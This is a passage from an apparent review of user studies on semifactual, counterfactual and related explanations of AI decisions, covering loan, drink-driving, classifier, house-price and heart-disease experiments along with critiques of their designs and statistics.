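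| Bank's decision | Explanation | What the applicant can do with it | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | Semifactual | ask for better terms | 3.60 |
| Accept | Counterfactual | avoid a change that would cost her the loan | 2.33 |
| Refuse | Semifactual | stop considering a change that would not help | 2.60 |
| Refuse | Counterfactual | make a change and get the loan | 4.53 |

One of the accepted applicants, Kate, had asked for $932 over six months. Her semifactual was that the bank would still accept her even if she asked for $2,841 and had four or five credit cards. Her counterfactual was that the bank would have refused her if she had asked for 44 months to repay and had less than $100 in savings. The semifactual describes an option she might like, while the counterfactual is a warning against a change she has no obvious reason to make. For a refused applicant, the counterfactual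 describes the appealing option.

The reversal comes more from the change in counterfactuals than from the change in semifactuals. The average for counterfactuals was 2.2 points higher after a refusal than after an acceptance, while the average for semifactuals was 1 point lower.

A high rating does not mean that the applicant could act on the explanation. Angelo, who had less than $100 in savings, asked for $7,408 over 60 months and was refused. According to his counterfactual, the bank would accept him if he repaid the loan in five months and gave up one of his two credit cards. Before interest, his monthly payments would rise from about $123 to about $1,482. Kenny and Huang report only the average rating for all three refusals, but from that average, this suggestion must have averaged at least 3.6 even if everyone gave the other two full marks, which is as high as the average for semifactuals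 after an acceptance.

A sample of fifteen people was enough to detect these differences because they were large. Kenny and Huang also averaged each person's ratings before comparing them, so they did not count one person's opinion several times. The study's material is weaker, because the result for acceptances rests on only three applicants.

In every pair, the two explanations also changed different features. Kate's semifactual changed the loan amount and her credit cards, while her counterfactual changed the repayment period and her savings. Raters who cared more about borrowing extra money than about savings would have preferred the semifactual for that reason alone. A fairer comparison would change the same feature in both explanations, as in the earlier example of Mark, whose bank would accept him at $65,000 and refuse him at $70,000. Mark would learn nearly the same thing about how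 much he can borrow from either statement, so the gap in ratings might be much smaller.

The semifactuals and counterfactuals differed in more than the words "even if". After an acceptance, the semifactuals were promises about what the bank "will still accept", while the counterfactuals described what it "would have" done. After a refusal, both kinds were about the future. The semifactual also always came first, but this can't explain the reversal because the order was the same for both decisions. To find out whether "even if" mattered, Kenny and Huang would have needed a version without those words, such as "We will also accept $2,841."

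Kenny and Huang deliberately left "useful" undefined. Because the ratings were fairly consistent, they think the participants settled on a common meaning. If so, it was probably something like "helps the applicant get what she wants", which fits all four averages and has little to do with understanding the model. They acknowledge showing only that people perceive semifactuals as useful. They did not ask whether any of the decisions were surprising, and giving a small loan to someone with over $1,000 in savings probably wasn't.

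### Does "even if" make a refusal look hopeless?

Kenny and Huang object to giving semifactuals to refused applicants for two reasons. First, it is debatable whether semifactuals convey anything useful, since the applicant learns that a change would fail but not which change would succeed. Second, semifactuals make the situation seem hopeless, which is an ethical problem if it leads people to accept a refusal they could have reversed.

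Neither problem arises after an acceptance. Kenny and Huang even think semifactuals improve fairness in this case, because they can reveal that half the down payment would be enough. A bank would not normally tell a customer this, since a larger down payment lowers its risk.

Aryal and Keane grant that a semifactual seems less helpful than a counterfactual after a loan refusal, but they think the applicant can still learn something from it. If the bank refuses her $70,000 and would also have refused her $10,000, it must consider her a poor risk even for a small loan. The amount is probably not the main reason for the refusal, so she can stop wondering whether she asked for too much.

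This is a reasonable answer to the first objection, although how much she learns depends on the change. Angelo's semifactual was that the bank would still refuse him if he asked for $6,505 and had over $1,000 in savings. Because $6,505 is close to the original $7,408, he learns little about whether a much smaller loan would succeed. But a man with less than $100 in savings would surely want to know, ideally before he started saving, that $1,000 would not be enough.

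The reply doesn't answer the second objection, and may even strengthen it. The more clearly a statement shows that the amount makes no difference, the worse the applicant's position looks, unless the bank adds what would make a difference. Aryal and Keane also cite Green (2008), who found that semifactuals help dissuade people from taking further action. That helps someone who is about to reapply in vain for a smaller loan. But nearly every refused applicant who could succeed by changing one thing could also change other things to no effect, so a bank that wanted to discourage her could choose from many true "even if" statements.

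Kenny and Huang's ratings don't show whether the worry is justified, because participants were judging information for strangers and nobody asked how it would make an applicant feel. A better test would put people in the applicant's position and ask whether they thought any change could get them the loan and what they would do next.

### Adding a reason

Aryal and Keane adapted this design for two studies. Each had 15 participants, all native English speakers recruited through Prolific, who read 32 loan scenarios. The bank accepted half of the applicants and refused the rest. For each applicant, participants saw two pieces of feedback and chose the one that would be more useful to the customer.

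In the first study, participants chose between two pieces of feedback that contained the same semifactual, but one also named a hidden feature that had helped to keep the decision the same. For example, a woman who asked for $2,063 over six months could be told that the bank would have accepted her even over 55 months, with or without the addition "because your Amount is $2063". Participants chose the longer version 69% of the time after an acceptance and 80% of the time after a refusal.

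Aryal and Keane illustrate the method with the phrase "as you have a fair credit score", from which the customer can tell what mattered and in which direction. The sample items are less informative. In the earlier example, the refused customer's explanation ends "because your Age is 57", so she has to guess whether she is too old or too young. She can't change her age, but she could challenge the decision.

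The longer version contains a reason and the shorter one doesn't, so people may prefer it for the reason and not because it is a better semifactual. Aryal and Keane could have checked this by adding a third option that gave only the reason, such as "We rejected your application because your age is 57." If people liked that just as much, the "even if" part would add nothing.

People may also prefer any explanation that contains "because". The participants could not know whether age had affected that customer's result, and the program had not tested a younger applicant. Testing a version that names a random feature would show whether people can tell a good reason from a bad one. Without that test, the 80% is evidence that refused customers would like a reason, but not that this method gives them the right one.

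The statistics are also weaker evidence than they seem. Fifteen people judging 16 applicants make 240 choices for each decision. Aryal and Keane report that chance would produce preferences this strong less than once in 10,000 times, but they appear to have treated the 240 choices as independent. One person's choices are related, because someone who likes reasons will tend to choose the longer version every time.

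At the opposite extreme, each participant would always choose the same kind of feedback. Then 69% would be about 10 of 15 people, and 15 coin tosses would give a split at least that uneven about 30% of the time. For 80%, or 12 of 15 people, the chance is 3.5%. The truth must lie between these extremes, so the preference after a refusal is probably real, and the preference after an acceptance is less certain.

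### Choosing the larger change

Aryal and Keane's second study used 15 new participants and left out the hidden features. Both statements in a pair changed the same feature, one by more than the other. For example, Aisha's loan repayments would take 1% of her income, and one statement was that the bank would have accepted her even at 4%, the other that it would have accepted her even at 2.5%. Participants chose the statement with the larger change 69% of the time after an acceptance and 81% of the time after a refusal. The same doubt about repeated choices applies.

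The statements with larger changes to a feature also showed a stronger "seesaw" between that feature and a hidden one. Aryal and Keane suggest that people may "know" at some level that another factor is at work and have some sense of its strength.

A simpler explanation is that the first statement gives Aisha more information. If the bank would accept her at 4%, it would presumably accept her at 2.5% too. Participants could work this out without thinking about hidden features. The study can't separate the two explanations because the size of the change and the strength of the pattern varied together. Testing pairs with equally large changes but different patterns would separate them.

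The result after a refusal bears on the worry about hopelessness. Esme, who has four existing loans, could hear that the bank would have refused her even with three, or even with two. The second message is bleaker, yet people usually chose it as more useful. Perhaps they thought she should know before she went to the trouble of paying off two loans. However, they had to choose one, and may have thought neither was much use. Kenny and Huang's average of 2.6 for semifactuals after a refusal makes this quite likely.

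Both options in every pair contained "even if", so neither study tests the effect of the phrase itself. The first study compares giving a reason with giving none, and the second compares a larger change with a smaller one.

### Earlier studies of convincing cases

Researchers had asked related questions years before in work on case-based reasoning, which handles a new case by comparing it with recorded ones. They called their explanations "a fortiori" arguments. For example, if a man who drank less than you was over the limit, you must be over it too. Citing the other man's case could convey much the same fact as a semifactual without the words "even if".

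Gates and Leake, in *Evaluating CBR Explanation Capabilities*, list the main studies with human participants. In the first, from 2003, Cunningham, Doyle and Loughrey asked 37 people how convincing they found predictions about blood alcohol that came with a similar case, a rule or no explanation. Cummins and Bridge report that people favoured cases over rules.

The best-known result comes from a 2004 paper by Doyle and colleagues, in which an expert compared two explanations, the most similar recorded case and one closer to the decision boundary, and preferred the second in eight out of nine comparisons. In the exception, a recorded case was identical to the new one. *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions* (2025) cites the 2004 paper for the claim that examples near class boundaries often offer more insight. But as Cummins and Bridge describe the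 experiment, it recorded which explanation one expert preferred, not how much insight each offered.

Cummins and Bridge ran a larger test with 30 staff and students from their own department. In each of six comparisons, people chose the more convincing of two cases that different programs had retrieved to explain a drink-driving prediction. The simplest program, Sim-Miss, beat the 2004 system by 27 choices to 2, with one person undecided. Since each person compared those two programs only once, this result largely avoids the problem of repeated choices.

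Bridge and Cummins (2005), in *Knowledge Lite Explanation Oriented Retrieval*, report separate results for participants who were new to the idea behind the research and those who already knew it. The first group preferred Sim-Miss by 13 to 1 and the second by 14 to 1, so prior knowledge doesn't explain the preference. Some people in the first group later repeated the test in the second, so there were probably fewer than 30 different participants.

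People also preferred Sim-Miss to Global-Sim, by 20 to 8, even though Global-Sim has an extra condition that guards against gaps like the refusals between Mark's $20,000 and $65,000. They could hardly have noticed a gap from looking at one case, and the programs were compared only on how convincing their cases were. Cummins and Bridge also used only correct predictions, so their results don't show whether such cases would make a wrong prediction just as convincing.

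Doctors tried a system of this kind at Kern Medical Center in California. It advised whether to admit babies with bronchiolitis, a viral infection of the lungs, and supported its advice with an earlier patient's case, a short text comparing the two patients and an estimate of its confidence. Doyle and Cunningham (2006) concluded in *An Evaluation of the Usefulness of Explanation in a CBR System* that such explanations make the system more useful to practitioners. Gates and Leake report that, after a preliminary evaluation, 106 experts took part in one study and 14 in another, but the 106 may be a count of patients.

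A follow-up gives reason for caution about usefulness ratings, because raters agreed less on whether an explanation was useful than on whether the advice was right. Walsh, Doyle and colleagues (2008), in *Comparison of the Evaluations of a Case-Based Reasoning Decision Support Tool*, collected ratings for 109 patients from the clinicians who had treated them and from two specialists. They measured agreement with kappa, which is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than by chance. Kappa was between 0.49 and 0.56 for whether the system's advice was right. Kappa for whether the earlier patient was a useful explanation was 0.36 between the treating clinicians and one specialist, and about zero for the other two pairings.

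A sample of the system's output suggests why opinions might differ. The system recommended admitting a baby aged 1.2 months, citing a baby of 1.8 months who had responded better to treatment. The argument was that if even the older baby needed admission, the younger one did too. But the older baby had more trouble breathing before treatment, so a doctor could fairly object that the comparison did not support the advice. The treating clinicians saw the output only on their next shift, after making their own decisions, so none of them had to rely on it.

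Doyle, in *A Knowledge-Light Mechanism for Explanation in Case-Based Reasoning*, thought that a case alone is often not enough, so the system's text could point out such weaknesses. In a study of a similar design, *The Best Way to Instil Confidence is by Being Right* (Nugent, Cunningham and Doyle, 2005) tested explanations with 12 people. When the system was unsure, it gave a warning and showed a case that supported a different prediction. Whether the system was right mattered to people's confidence, and the warnings appeared to damage that confidence. This is a drawback if the aim is to persuade. But people ought to be less confident in a prediction when the system is uncertain, so the lower ratings may mean that the warnings worked.

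## Tests of understanding: what people learn from being shown that an output stays the same

People can call an explanation useful and still learn little from it about the model, so testing what they learned requires questions with right and wrong answers. Aryal and Keane asked participants which "even if" statement would help a customer more, but did not ask them to predict the bank's decision on the next application.

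### Three kinds of test

In a prediction test, people see an input and say what the model will output. If they can also see an explanation, it can reveal the answer. Someone who reads "If you had asked for $70,000, we would have refused you" can tell that the bank accepted the actual application, without knowing anything about how the model works. Testing people on new inputs without explanations shows what they have learned.

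Researchers can also ask participants which features matter to the model. To grade the answers, they need to know which features the model actually uses, which is easy if they wrote its rules and hard if it is a neural network. People can do well on these questions and still be bad at predicting the model's outputs. For example, someone might know that loan size and credit score both matter but have no idea how large a loan the bank will approve.

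Finally, researchers can have people study the model's decisions and then make their own, such as whether to drive after a few drinks. This is closer to how people use explanations in everyday life. But the usual score is how often someone agrees with the model, so a person who blindly trusts a good model will score well.

### Semifactuals with nothing to compare them to

Gajcin and colleagues appear to have run the only published prediction test of semifactuals proper. Their 90 participants learned about a computer agent that moves around a five-by-five grid and tries to shoot a dragon. Trees and walls can block the shot, and the agent can chop them down or go around them. Each participant studied nine situations, each with a semifactual meant to show why the agent had not chopped or had not fired. They then saw situations without explanations and predicted the agent's next action.

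Three groups of participants each saw semifactuals from a different program. The group that used S-GEN, the method built to find changes a customer would like, predicted 69% of the actions correctly. The groups that used the two programs designed for such agents predicted 75% and 78% correctly. These differences were small enough to be due to chance.

Scores of around 70% are well above chance when the agent has six actions to choose from, but anyone who understands the game can guess many of the agent's moves, such as firing when the dragon is in line and nothing is in the way. Gajcin and colleagues write that semifactuals may improve understanding, but their experiment could not have shown this because every group saw semifactuals. There was no comparison with counterfactuals or with no explanation. No published experiment appears to have tested whether people understand a model better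 with semifactuals than without them.

### Two experiments on alterfactuals

The closest substitute is a pair of experiments on alterfactuals, which also show people a changed input with the same output. Participants saw the changes in tables or pictures, without an "even if" sentence. The experiments therefore test whether it helps people to see that the output stays the same, but not the effect of the "even if" wording.

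For the first experiment, in 2022, Mertes and colleagues invented a system that detects forged historical documents. It classed a document as forged if it had 50 words or fewer, or if it had 51 to 150 words and the parchment was light or medium in colour. It classed everything else as authentic. The number of words therefore always mattered, the parchment's colour sometimes did, and the document's year never did. Participants did not know these rules.

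One forged document had 40 words on dark parchment and dated from 150 BC. Its alterfactual had light parchment and a date of AD 200. Its counterfactual had 51 words and was otherwise the same.

For their second experiment, Mertes, Huber and colleagues (2024, *Relevant Irrelevance*) trained one neural network to sort pictures of shoes into ankle boots and sneakers, and another to generate altered pictures. The alterfactual pictures changed features such as the shoe's colour or the width of the boot's shaft, while the counterfactual pictures added or removed the shaft. Participants moved a slider to turn the original picture into the altered one.

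The table compares the two experiments. The effect size d is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of scores within a group. By convention, 0.5 is a medium effect and 0.8 a large one.

| | 2022 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Model | invented rules about documents | neural network for shoes, 96.7% accurate |
| Participants | 113 online workers, aged 24 to 71 | 131 people recruited at a university, aged 18 to 29 |
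| Groups | no explanation, alterfactuals, counterfactuals, both | the same four |
| Prediction test | eight documents, with explanations available | eight pictures, with explanations available and the answer given after each |
| Questions about features | how far each of three features mattered | how far each of four features mattered |
| Effect of alterfactuals on prediction | no reliable difference | better than no explanation (d = 0.79) and than counterfactuals (d = 0.51) |
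| Effect of alterfactuals on understanding of features | better than no explanation (d = 0.82) and than counterfactuals (d = 0.89) | no reliable difference |
| Effect of giving both | worse than alterfactuals alone on features (d = 1.24) | better at prediction than no explanation (d = 0.97) and than counterfactuals (d = 0.69) |

The gain in 2022 came mainly from the parchment, the feature that mattered only sometimes. On that feature, alterfactuals had an advantage of 1.80 over counterfactuals.

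The parchment result is relevant to semifactuals even though the explanations were called alterfactuals. An alterfactual is supposed to stay at the same distance from the decision boundary as the original. But the 40-word document needed only 11 more words to pass as authentic on dark parchment, and 111 more on light parchment. Changing the colour from dark to light therefore left the output the same but moved the document away from the boundary, which makes this example an ordinary semifactual. Participants shown alterfactuals may have noticed that the colour changed for very short documents and stayed fixed for longer ones, and so learned that colour matters only sometimes. The result is the best hint in either experiment that semifactuals can teach people something about a model.

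It is only a hint, because the groups were small and no longer random. Participants had to click a button to see each explanation, and Mertes and colleagues moved everyone who never clicked into the group without explanations. The published test statistics imply that this left about 15 people with alterfactuals, 19 with counterfactuals and 11 with both, against 68 with neither. Some of those 68 had ignored the explanations they were offered and may have been less careful throughout, which would make any explanation look better by comparison. Such carelessness is less likely to explain the advantage of alterfactuals over counterfactuals, since everyone in both groups had opened at least one explanation.

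### Why the results differ

The two experiments found benefits on opposite tests. In the experiment by Mertes and colleagues, the group without explanations did very well on the questions about features, which left little room for improvement. The researchers suggest that people already know what distinguishes a boot from a sneaker. They also acknowledge that the answers they scored as correct may not be completely accurate, because they chose the features using their own experience and two standard tools for estimating what a network relies on.

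Knowing about shoes helped less with prediction, because the network had misclassified four of the eight pictures. Participants had to work out when the network would be wrong, and alterfactuals apparently helped. The results do not show whether they helped more with the four mistakes, which would have been the most interesting comparison for understanding surprising outputs.

To predict the forgery detector's outputs, by contrast, participants needed to know roughly where the limits of 50 and 150 words lay. An alterfactual could not show them this because it never changed the number of words.

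However, the pictures may have revealed the network's answer. Participants in the 2024 study knew that the network gave the original and the alterfactual the same label. If the altered picture was plainly a boot, they could conclude that the network had called the original a boot too, however odd that seemed. They would have learned the output for that picture, but perhaps nothing about the next one. Counterfactual pictures should have allowed the reverse inference, yet people who saw only those did not do reliably better than people with no explanation. This may be because the counterfactuals changed the shoes as little as possible, which could have made their new class hard to see. Hiding the explanations during the test, as Gajcin and colleagues did, would show how much people had learned about the network.

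The results may also differ less than they seem to. For prediction in 2022, the paper reports an F value of 2.63 with a p-value of 0.217, but that F value would give a p-value of about 0.05. If the F value is correct, the groups came close to differing reliably at prediction as well. In 2024, the advantage of alterfactuals over counterfactuals was only narrowly significant (p = 0.042), with no sign of a correction for comparing six pairs of groups. Their advantage over no explanation was much clearer.

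Giving people both kinds of explanation seemed to hurt in 2022 and help in 2024. Mertes and colleagues blamed the 2022 result on too much information, which is plausible, since participants had to compare three columns of values for each document. In the 2024 study, which used shoes, they could look at one change at a time and found out after each prediction whether they had been right. But the 2022 result rests on about 11 people. In 2024, adding alterfactuals to counterfactuals helped, but there is little evidence that adding counterfactuals to alterfactuals helps, since the group with both did not do reliably better than the group with alterfactuals alone (d = 0.18).

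Satisfaction ratings alone would not have revealed these results, because they did not differ reliably between the groups in either experiment. In 2024, the average ratings were 3.54 for counterfactuals, 3.65 for alterfactuals and 3.58 for both.

### Changing only the wording

Celar and Byrne (2023), in *How people reason with counterfactual and causal explanations for Artificial Intelligence decisions*, kept the cases and features the same and changed the wording of the explanation. They told participants about an app that estimates whether someone is over the legal alcohol limit for driving. It uses the person's weight, gender, units of alcohol drunk, time spent drinking and whether they have eaten. One group read counterfactual explanations, for example that Zoe would have been over the limit if she had drunk more units. Another read causal explanations, for example that she was under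 the limit because she drank few units.

Each participant read about 16 people, along with the app's decision and explanation for each, and rated how helpful each explanation was. They then read about 16 new people with no decision or explanation. Half of the participants did the same task with an unfamiliar subject, an app that judges whether chemicals are safe to handle. Celar and Byrne made these cases by relabelling the features of the drinkers, so the logic was identical.

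The first two experiments used correct decisions. In the other two, the app gave the opposite of the correct decision every time, with explanations to match, such as that drinking less would have put someone over the limit. An answer counted as accurate when it agreed with the app, even if the app was wrong:

| Experiment | App | Task | People | Accuracy, driving | Accuracy, chemicals | More accurate wording |
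|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | predict the app's decision | 177 | 66% | 56% | neither |
| 2 | right | make one's own decision | 173 | 63% | 57% | counterfactual |
| 3a | wrong | predict the app's decision | 184 | 42% | 52% | neither |
| 3b | wrong | make one's own decision | 186 | 43% | 53% | neither |

These groups total 720 people, although the abstract gives 731. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, so nobody learned the app's behaviour very well. All the cases were close to the legal limit, which made them hard.

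In the first experiment, people rated counterfactuals as more helpful than causal explanations but predicted the app's decisions no better after reading them. This shows that people can rate one kind of explanation as more helpful without understanding more from it, which is a good reason to be careful with high ratings for semifactuals.

The second experiment asked people whether they would be prepared to drive, or to handle the chemical. Here counterfactuals did improve accuracy, though the effect was small and did not appear in every case. Counterfactuals helped when the right answer was that driving was safe, and causal explanations helped when it was unsafe. Celar and Byrne point out that the better explanation in both situations was the one that mentioned the bad outcome. The counterfactual for a man under the limit was that he would have been over it if he had not eaten, and the causal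 explanation for a man over the limit was that he was over it because he had not eaten.

If that is the reason, semifactuals should help most after bad outcomes. "Even if he had eaten, he would still have been over the limit" mentions the bad outcome, whereas "Even if he had not eaten, he would still have been under the limit" does not. Kenny and Huang's participants, however, rated semifactuals as more useful after an acceptance than after a refusal. Nobody has tested the prediction, but researchers could do so by repeating Celar and Byrne's second experiment with an added group that reads semifactuals.

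### When the app contradicted what people knew

The experiments in which the app made wrong decisions are the most relevant to counterintuitive outputs. After seeing 16 examples from an app whose decisions about alcohol were reversed, people correctly predicted its decisions about new drinkers only 42% of the time, which is worse than the 50% expected from guessing. People who saw a similarly reversed app for chemicals were right 52% of the time, because they had no beliefs about chemicals to mislead them.

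The participants rated the explanations as much less helpful for driving than for chemicals, which suggests that they saw something was wrong. Yet when they had to predict what the app would do next, they seem to have relied on what they knew about alcohol and assumed the app would get it right. They were also more confident about the drinkers than about the chemicals.

Neither wording overcame this. A counterfactual saying that Zoe would have been over the limit if she had drunk less describes the app's behavior correctly, but people apparently took it as a mistake rather than a clue to the next decision. The same could easily happen with "even if" explanations. A doctor who reads something odd about asthma in an explanation from the pneumonia model may decide the explanation is wrong and keep assuming that the model treats asthma as a danger.

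This conclusion is limited because all participants read explanations, and people without them might have done even worse. The app was also an extreme case, since it was wrong every time. A model with one strange feature among many sensible ones might be easier to learn, because people could keep most of their beliefs, or harder, because they would have fewer chances to notice the strange one. Celar and Byrne also did not test telling people directly that the app had the effect of alcohol reversed, which would be an obvious way to explain it.

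### One value or a range

A semifactual usually names a single value. If Mark is told "Even if you had asked for $65,000, we would have accepted you", he has to work out for himself what would happen at $50,000. Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, studied a similar choice for counterfactuals, between point counterfactuals, which give one value for each feature, and interval counterfactuals, which give a range. In their study, the range covered a tenth of the feature's full range.

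The study's 236 participants estimated the prices of Dutch houses with help from a model that used ten features, such as living area and year of construction. Explanations described changes that would lower the model's prediction by €50,000. One group saw point counterfactuals, another saw intervals, a third saw scores for how much each feature had contributed, and a fourth saw no explanations.

In the first part, people saw 20 houses with the model's prediction and their group's explanation, if it had one, and estimated the true price. People given intervals made reliably smaller errors than those given no explanation, while the difference for people given point counterfactuals was close to reliable (p = 0.079). In the second part, people saw 20 more houses without the prediction or the explanation, and estimated both the true price and what the model would predict. No kind of explanation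 made a reliable difference to either estimate. In the third part, people chose for each of 30 houses whether to use the model's estimate or their own. The group with intervals chose the model more often than the group without explanations, but only when they could see all ten features.

Röber and colleagues conclude that intervals are clearly superior, a stronger claim than their results support. On their standardised scale, errors in the first part were lower by 0.164 with intervals, which was statistically significant, and by 0.123 with points, which just missed significance. The difference between the two groups was not reliable.

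The first part also probably didn't measure understanding, because the model's prediction was on the screen and people could improve their estimates just by staying close to it. People shown intervals relied on the model more when they had the choice, and participants generally made larger errors when they relied on themselves. The second part was the proper test of prediction, and intervals did not help people in that part.

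The study gives a reason to try ranges in semifactuals, but not much evidence that they work there. The bank could write "We would have accepted any amount from $20,000 to $65,000", provided it had checked the whole range. The better argument for this wording is that Mark learns more from it and doesn't have to guess what "even if" implies about the amounts in between. But if readers already take "even if" to cover those amounts, as some linguists' accounts predict, stating the range may add less than it does for counterfactuals. A test could compare the two wordings by asking people to predict the bank's decision for $50,000 and for $70,000.

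### Inferring what the explanation leaves out

Wrong conclusions can also come from true explanations. Xuan, Small and colleagues (2024), in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, tested whether people notice what an explanation does not tell them. They showed 200 people in the UK explanations of a simple model that predicts the risk of a chronic disease from measurements such as glucose and body mass index. Each person saw four kinds of explanation:

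- a bar chart of how important each feature is to the model overall;
- a map of how the prediction for one patient changes as two features vary;
- a counterfactual in words;
- the model itself, as a formula or a decision tree.

For each explanation, participants judged two statements as "true", "false" or "cannot infer". The explanation was enough to tell whether the first statement was true or false. The second sounded relevant but went beyond the explanation, so the right answer was "cannot infer". For counterfactuals, the second statement was about the importance of the features mentioned. A counterfactual can show that raising two measurements would change a prediction, but not whether those two matter more than the others.

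Only 53% of participants correctly judged the statement that could be decided from the counterfactual, compared with 68% for the bar chart and 85% for the map. On the statement that went beyond what the counterfactual showed, 39% recognised that they could not infer the answer. This was the best result of the four, but guessing among the three answers would give 33%.

Participants who wrongly thought they could infer an answer were more confident than those who saw that they could not, both for the bar chart and for the model itself. For counterfactuals, the two groups' confidence did not differ reliably.

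Semifactuals can lead to a similar mistake. In the toy hiring example, the full-time applicant who reads "Even if you had asked for $5,000, we would still have hired you" may wrongly conclude that salary is unimportant to the model. Xuan and colleagues' method would show how many people make this mistake. Participants would read the sentence and judge two claims: that the employer would have hired this applicant at $5,000, which is true, and that salary matters less than the type of contract, which they cannot infer from the sentence.

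The map, which also did well, shows where the output changes and where it stays the same, so it contains many counterfactuals and semifactuals at once. A bank could draw a strip of loan amounts for Mark, coloured to show which ones the model accepts. The study can't show that such a picture would work better than a sentence with the same content, because the map gave participants far more information than the counterfactual did. And the map did worse than the counterfactual on the statement that went too far, so a bank using one would still need to say what it leaves out.

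### Taking a prediction for a cause

Another mistake is to treat an explanation of a model as advice about the world. In *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems’ predictions skew lay users’ causal intuitions*, Tešić and Hahn (2022) asked people to imagine that their friend Tom wants a higher salary and that an AI system predicts he earns less than £30,000 a year. Participants considered nine facts about employees. Some, such as having an advanced degree, plausibly affect pay. Others are more likely to result from high pay, such as renting a penthouse, or to be unrelated to it, such as owning an office plant.

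The first experiment had 93 participants in three groups. One group heard nothing about an AI system, another heard its prediction, and the third heard the prediction and read a counterfactual for every fact. The counterfactual for the plant was that the system would have predicted a salary of at least £30,000 if Tom had owned one. Everyone then rated from 0 to 100 how strongly they expected people with office plants to earn more, and how strongly they would recommend that Tom buy one in the hope of raising his salary.

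People who read counterfactuals recommended buying a plant more strongly than either of the other groups did, but they were no more inclined than people who had seen only the prediction to expect that plant owners earn more. So the counterfactuals made buying a plant seem a better way to get higher pay. The effect was fairly small, and it did not appear for an advanced degree or the choice between the public and private sectors, which people already thought would help.

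The second experiment repeated the first with 271 new participants, half of whom also saw a note. It began "AI systems learn correlations in data" and explained that a factor linked to higher pay does not necessarily cause it. For people who read counterfactuals, it added that the explanations were also about these correlations. The note lowered their recommendations to about the level of the people who had seen only the prediction. Tešić and Hahn showed the note on its own page and again before the questions about each fact, so a line of small print at the end of a letter might have a much smaller effect.

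A counterfactual about the pneumonia model could cause serious harm. Someone who reads "If this patient had not had asthma, the model would have classed her as high-risk" might think that asthma protects people. The likely reason for the pattern is that asthmatic patients received intensive care. A note about correlation would help, but mentioning the intensive care would help more.

"Even if" explanations probably carry the opposite risk. In the painkiller experiment, people rated a decision as less of a cause after thinking about how things could have turned out the same. Someone who reads "Even if Tom had had a master's degree, the system would still have predicted a salary below £30,000" may advise him against getting one. But the sentence describes only the system's prediction for Tom. A degree might raise his actual salary by thousands of pounds and leave it just short of £30,000, or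 the system might ignore degrees. Tešić and Hahn's warning against seeing a cause where there is none would not correct this mistake. A note for semifactuals would have to explain that a change can have a real effect without altering the system's prediction.

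## Studies of model outputs that go against expectation

No published experiment appears to have tested whether "even if" explanations help people understand model outputs they find surprising. The closest is a study of heart-disease predictions in which people could ask which changes would leave a prediction the same. Researchers have tried other kinds of explanation on surprising outputs. Some of these acknowledge the reader's expectation before contradicting it, much as "even if" does.

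### Asking what would leave a prediction the same

In *Influence of Context on Users' Views about Explanations for Decision-Tree Predictions*, Maruf, Zukerman and colleagues (2023) used the health records of 2,874 people to build and test a decision tree that predicts a high or low risk of a coronary event, such as a heart attack. They then asked 89 people to imagine being each of three patients. For each patient, participants guessed the prediction, saw the tree's actual prediction with a short explanation, and received a goal: to understand the prediction, to change it or to keep it. Participants chose at least three of six follow-up questions and rated the answers from 1 to 7.

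One of the questions was "Which factor changes will result in the same prediction for me?" The answer for a 57-year-old man at high risk was that changing any one of several factors, including his weight, smoking and blood pressure, would not change the prediction. It added that if he took up smoking more than 28 cigarettes a day, he would stay at high risk even if his HDL ("good") cholesterol improved to the optimal level.

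When the goal was to understand or change the prediction, the counterfactual question, about changes that would give a different prediction, ranked first of the six and the semifactual question ranked last. When the goal was to keep a prediction of low risk, the semifactual question ranked first and the counterfactual question second. This broadly fits Kenny and Huang's loan study, in which people rated semifactuals as more useful than counterfactuals only after an acceptance. But each goal was always paired with the same patient, so the rankings may partly reflect differences between the patients.

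People's choice of questions shows what they wanted to know but doesn't measure what they learned. Those who did ask the semifactual question rated its answer about as useful for understanding as those who asked the counterfactual question rated theirs (5.86 versus 6.05).

Participants could also ask about one feature of their choice. If the tree had relied on that feature, the answer could pair a semifactual with a counterfactual. For the man at high risk, a fall in HDL cholesterol from borderline to low would not change the prediction, but a rise to optimal would change it to low risk. Participants trying to understand the prediction rated only the paired answer as reliably more complete than the short explanation (6.25 against 5.38). This suggests that people like to see both sides of the decision boundary for one feature, though they did not rate the paired answer reliably higher than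 the purely semifactual one (5.48).

Maruf and colleagues planned to check whether surprise affected the ratings, but they dropped the analysis because participants' guesses differed from the tree's prediction in only 13% of cases. They had also removed two branches of the tree that seemed unintuitive and were often wrong, to make its results look credible. That was sensible for their purposes, but it removed the kind of prediction that a test of counterintuitive outputs would need.

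### Granting the expectation, then denying it

Surprise played a larger part in an earlier experiment by the same group. *Explaining Decision-Tree Predictions by Addressing Potential Conflicts between Predictions and Plausible Expectations* (Maruf, Zukerman and colleagues, 2021) used two decision trees. One predicts whether a childcare center will prioritize a child, put them on the waiting list or reject them. The other predicts whether a customer will leave a telecommunications company.

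Their program works out what a person might expect by looking at one feature at a time. In the childcare data, 54% of children whose current childcare is good go on the waiting list and 11% get priority. Someone who knows only that a child's current childcare is good would expect the waiting list. The program finds a conflict if the tree predicts something else, or if a feature that seems important plays no part in the prediction. A feature plays a part only if the tree checks it on the way to that prediction.

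The explanation then states the expectation and contradicts it. For one child, the text begins "From the data, one might expect" and gives the percentages 54 and 11. A sentence beginning "However" then adds that, among children in average health whose parents have challenging jobs, those with good childcare are almost certain to get priority. The basic explanation, used for comparison, gives only the features that led to the prediction.

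The experiment had 83 participants, 41 for childcare and 42 for telecommunications. For each case they saw the features and the relevant percentages, guessed the outcome, and learned what the tree had predicted. They then rated the two explanations side by side and said which they preferred. The table gives a childcare example of each type of conflict and shows how often people chose the "however" text when they preferred one of the two:

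| What is surprising | Example | Childcare | Telecommunications |
|---|---|---|---|
| The predicted outcome seemed unlikely | Children with very insecure childcare are less likely than others to be wait-listed (19% against 34%), but this child is | 33 of 45 | 46 of 67 |
| A particular other outcome seemed likelier | A child with good childcare gets priority instead of a place on the waiting list | 33 of 46 | 23 of 29 |
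| Another outcome seemed likelier, and the feature plays no part | Children whose parents have ordinary jobs are more often wait-listed than given priority (47% against 19%), but this child gets priority whatever the parents' jobs | 38 of 52 | 34 of 65 |
| Only that the feature plays no part | Challenging jobs make priority likelier (46% against 32% overall), and this child gets priority, but not because of the parents' jobs | 8 of 14 | 14 of 34 |

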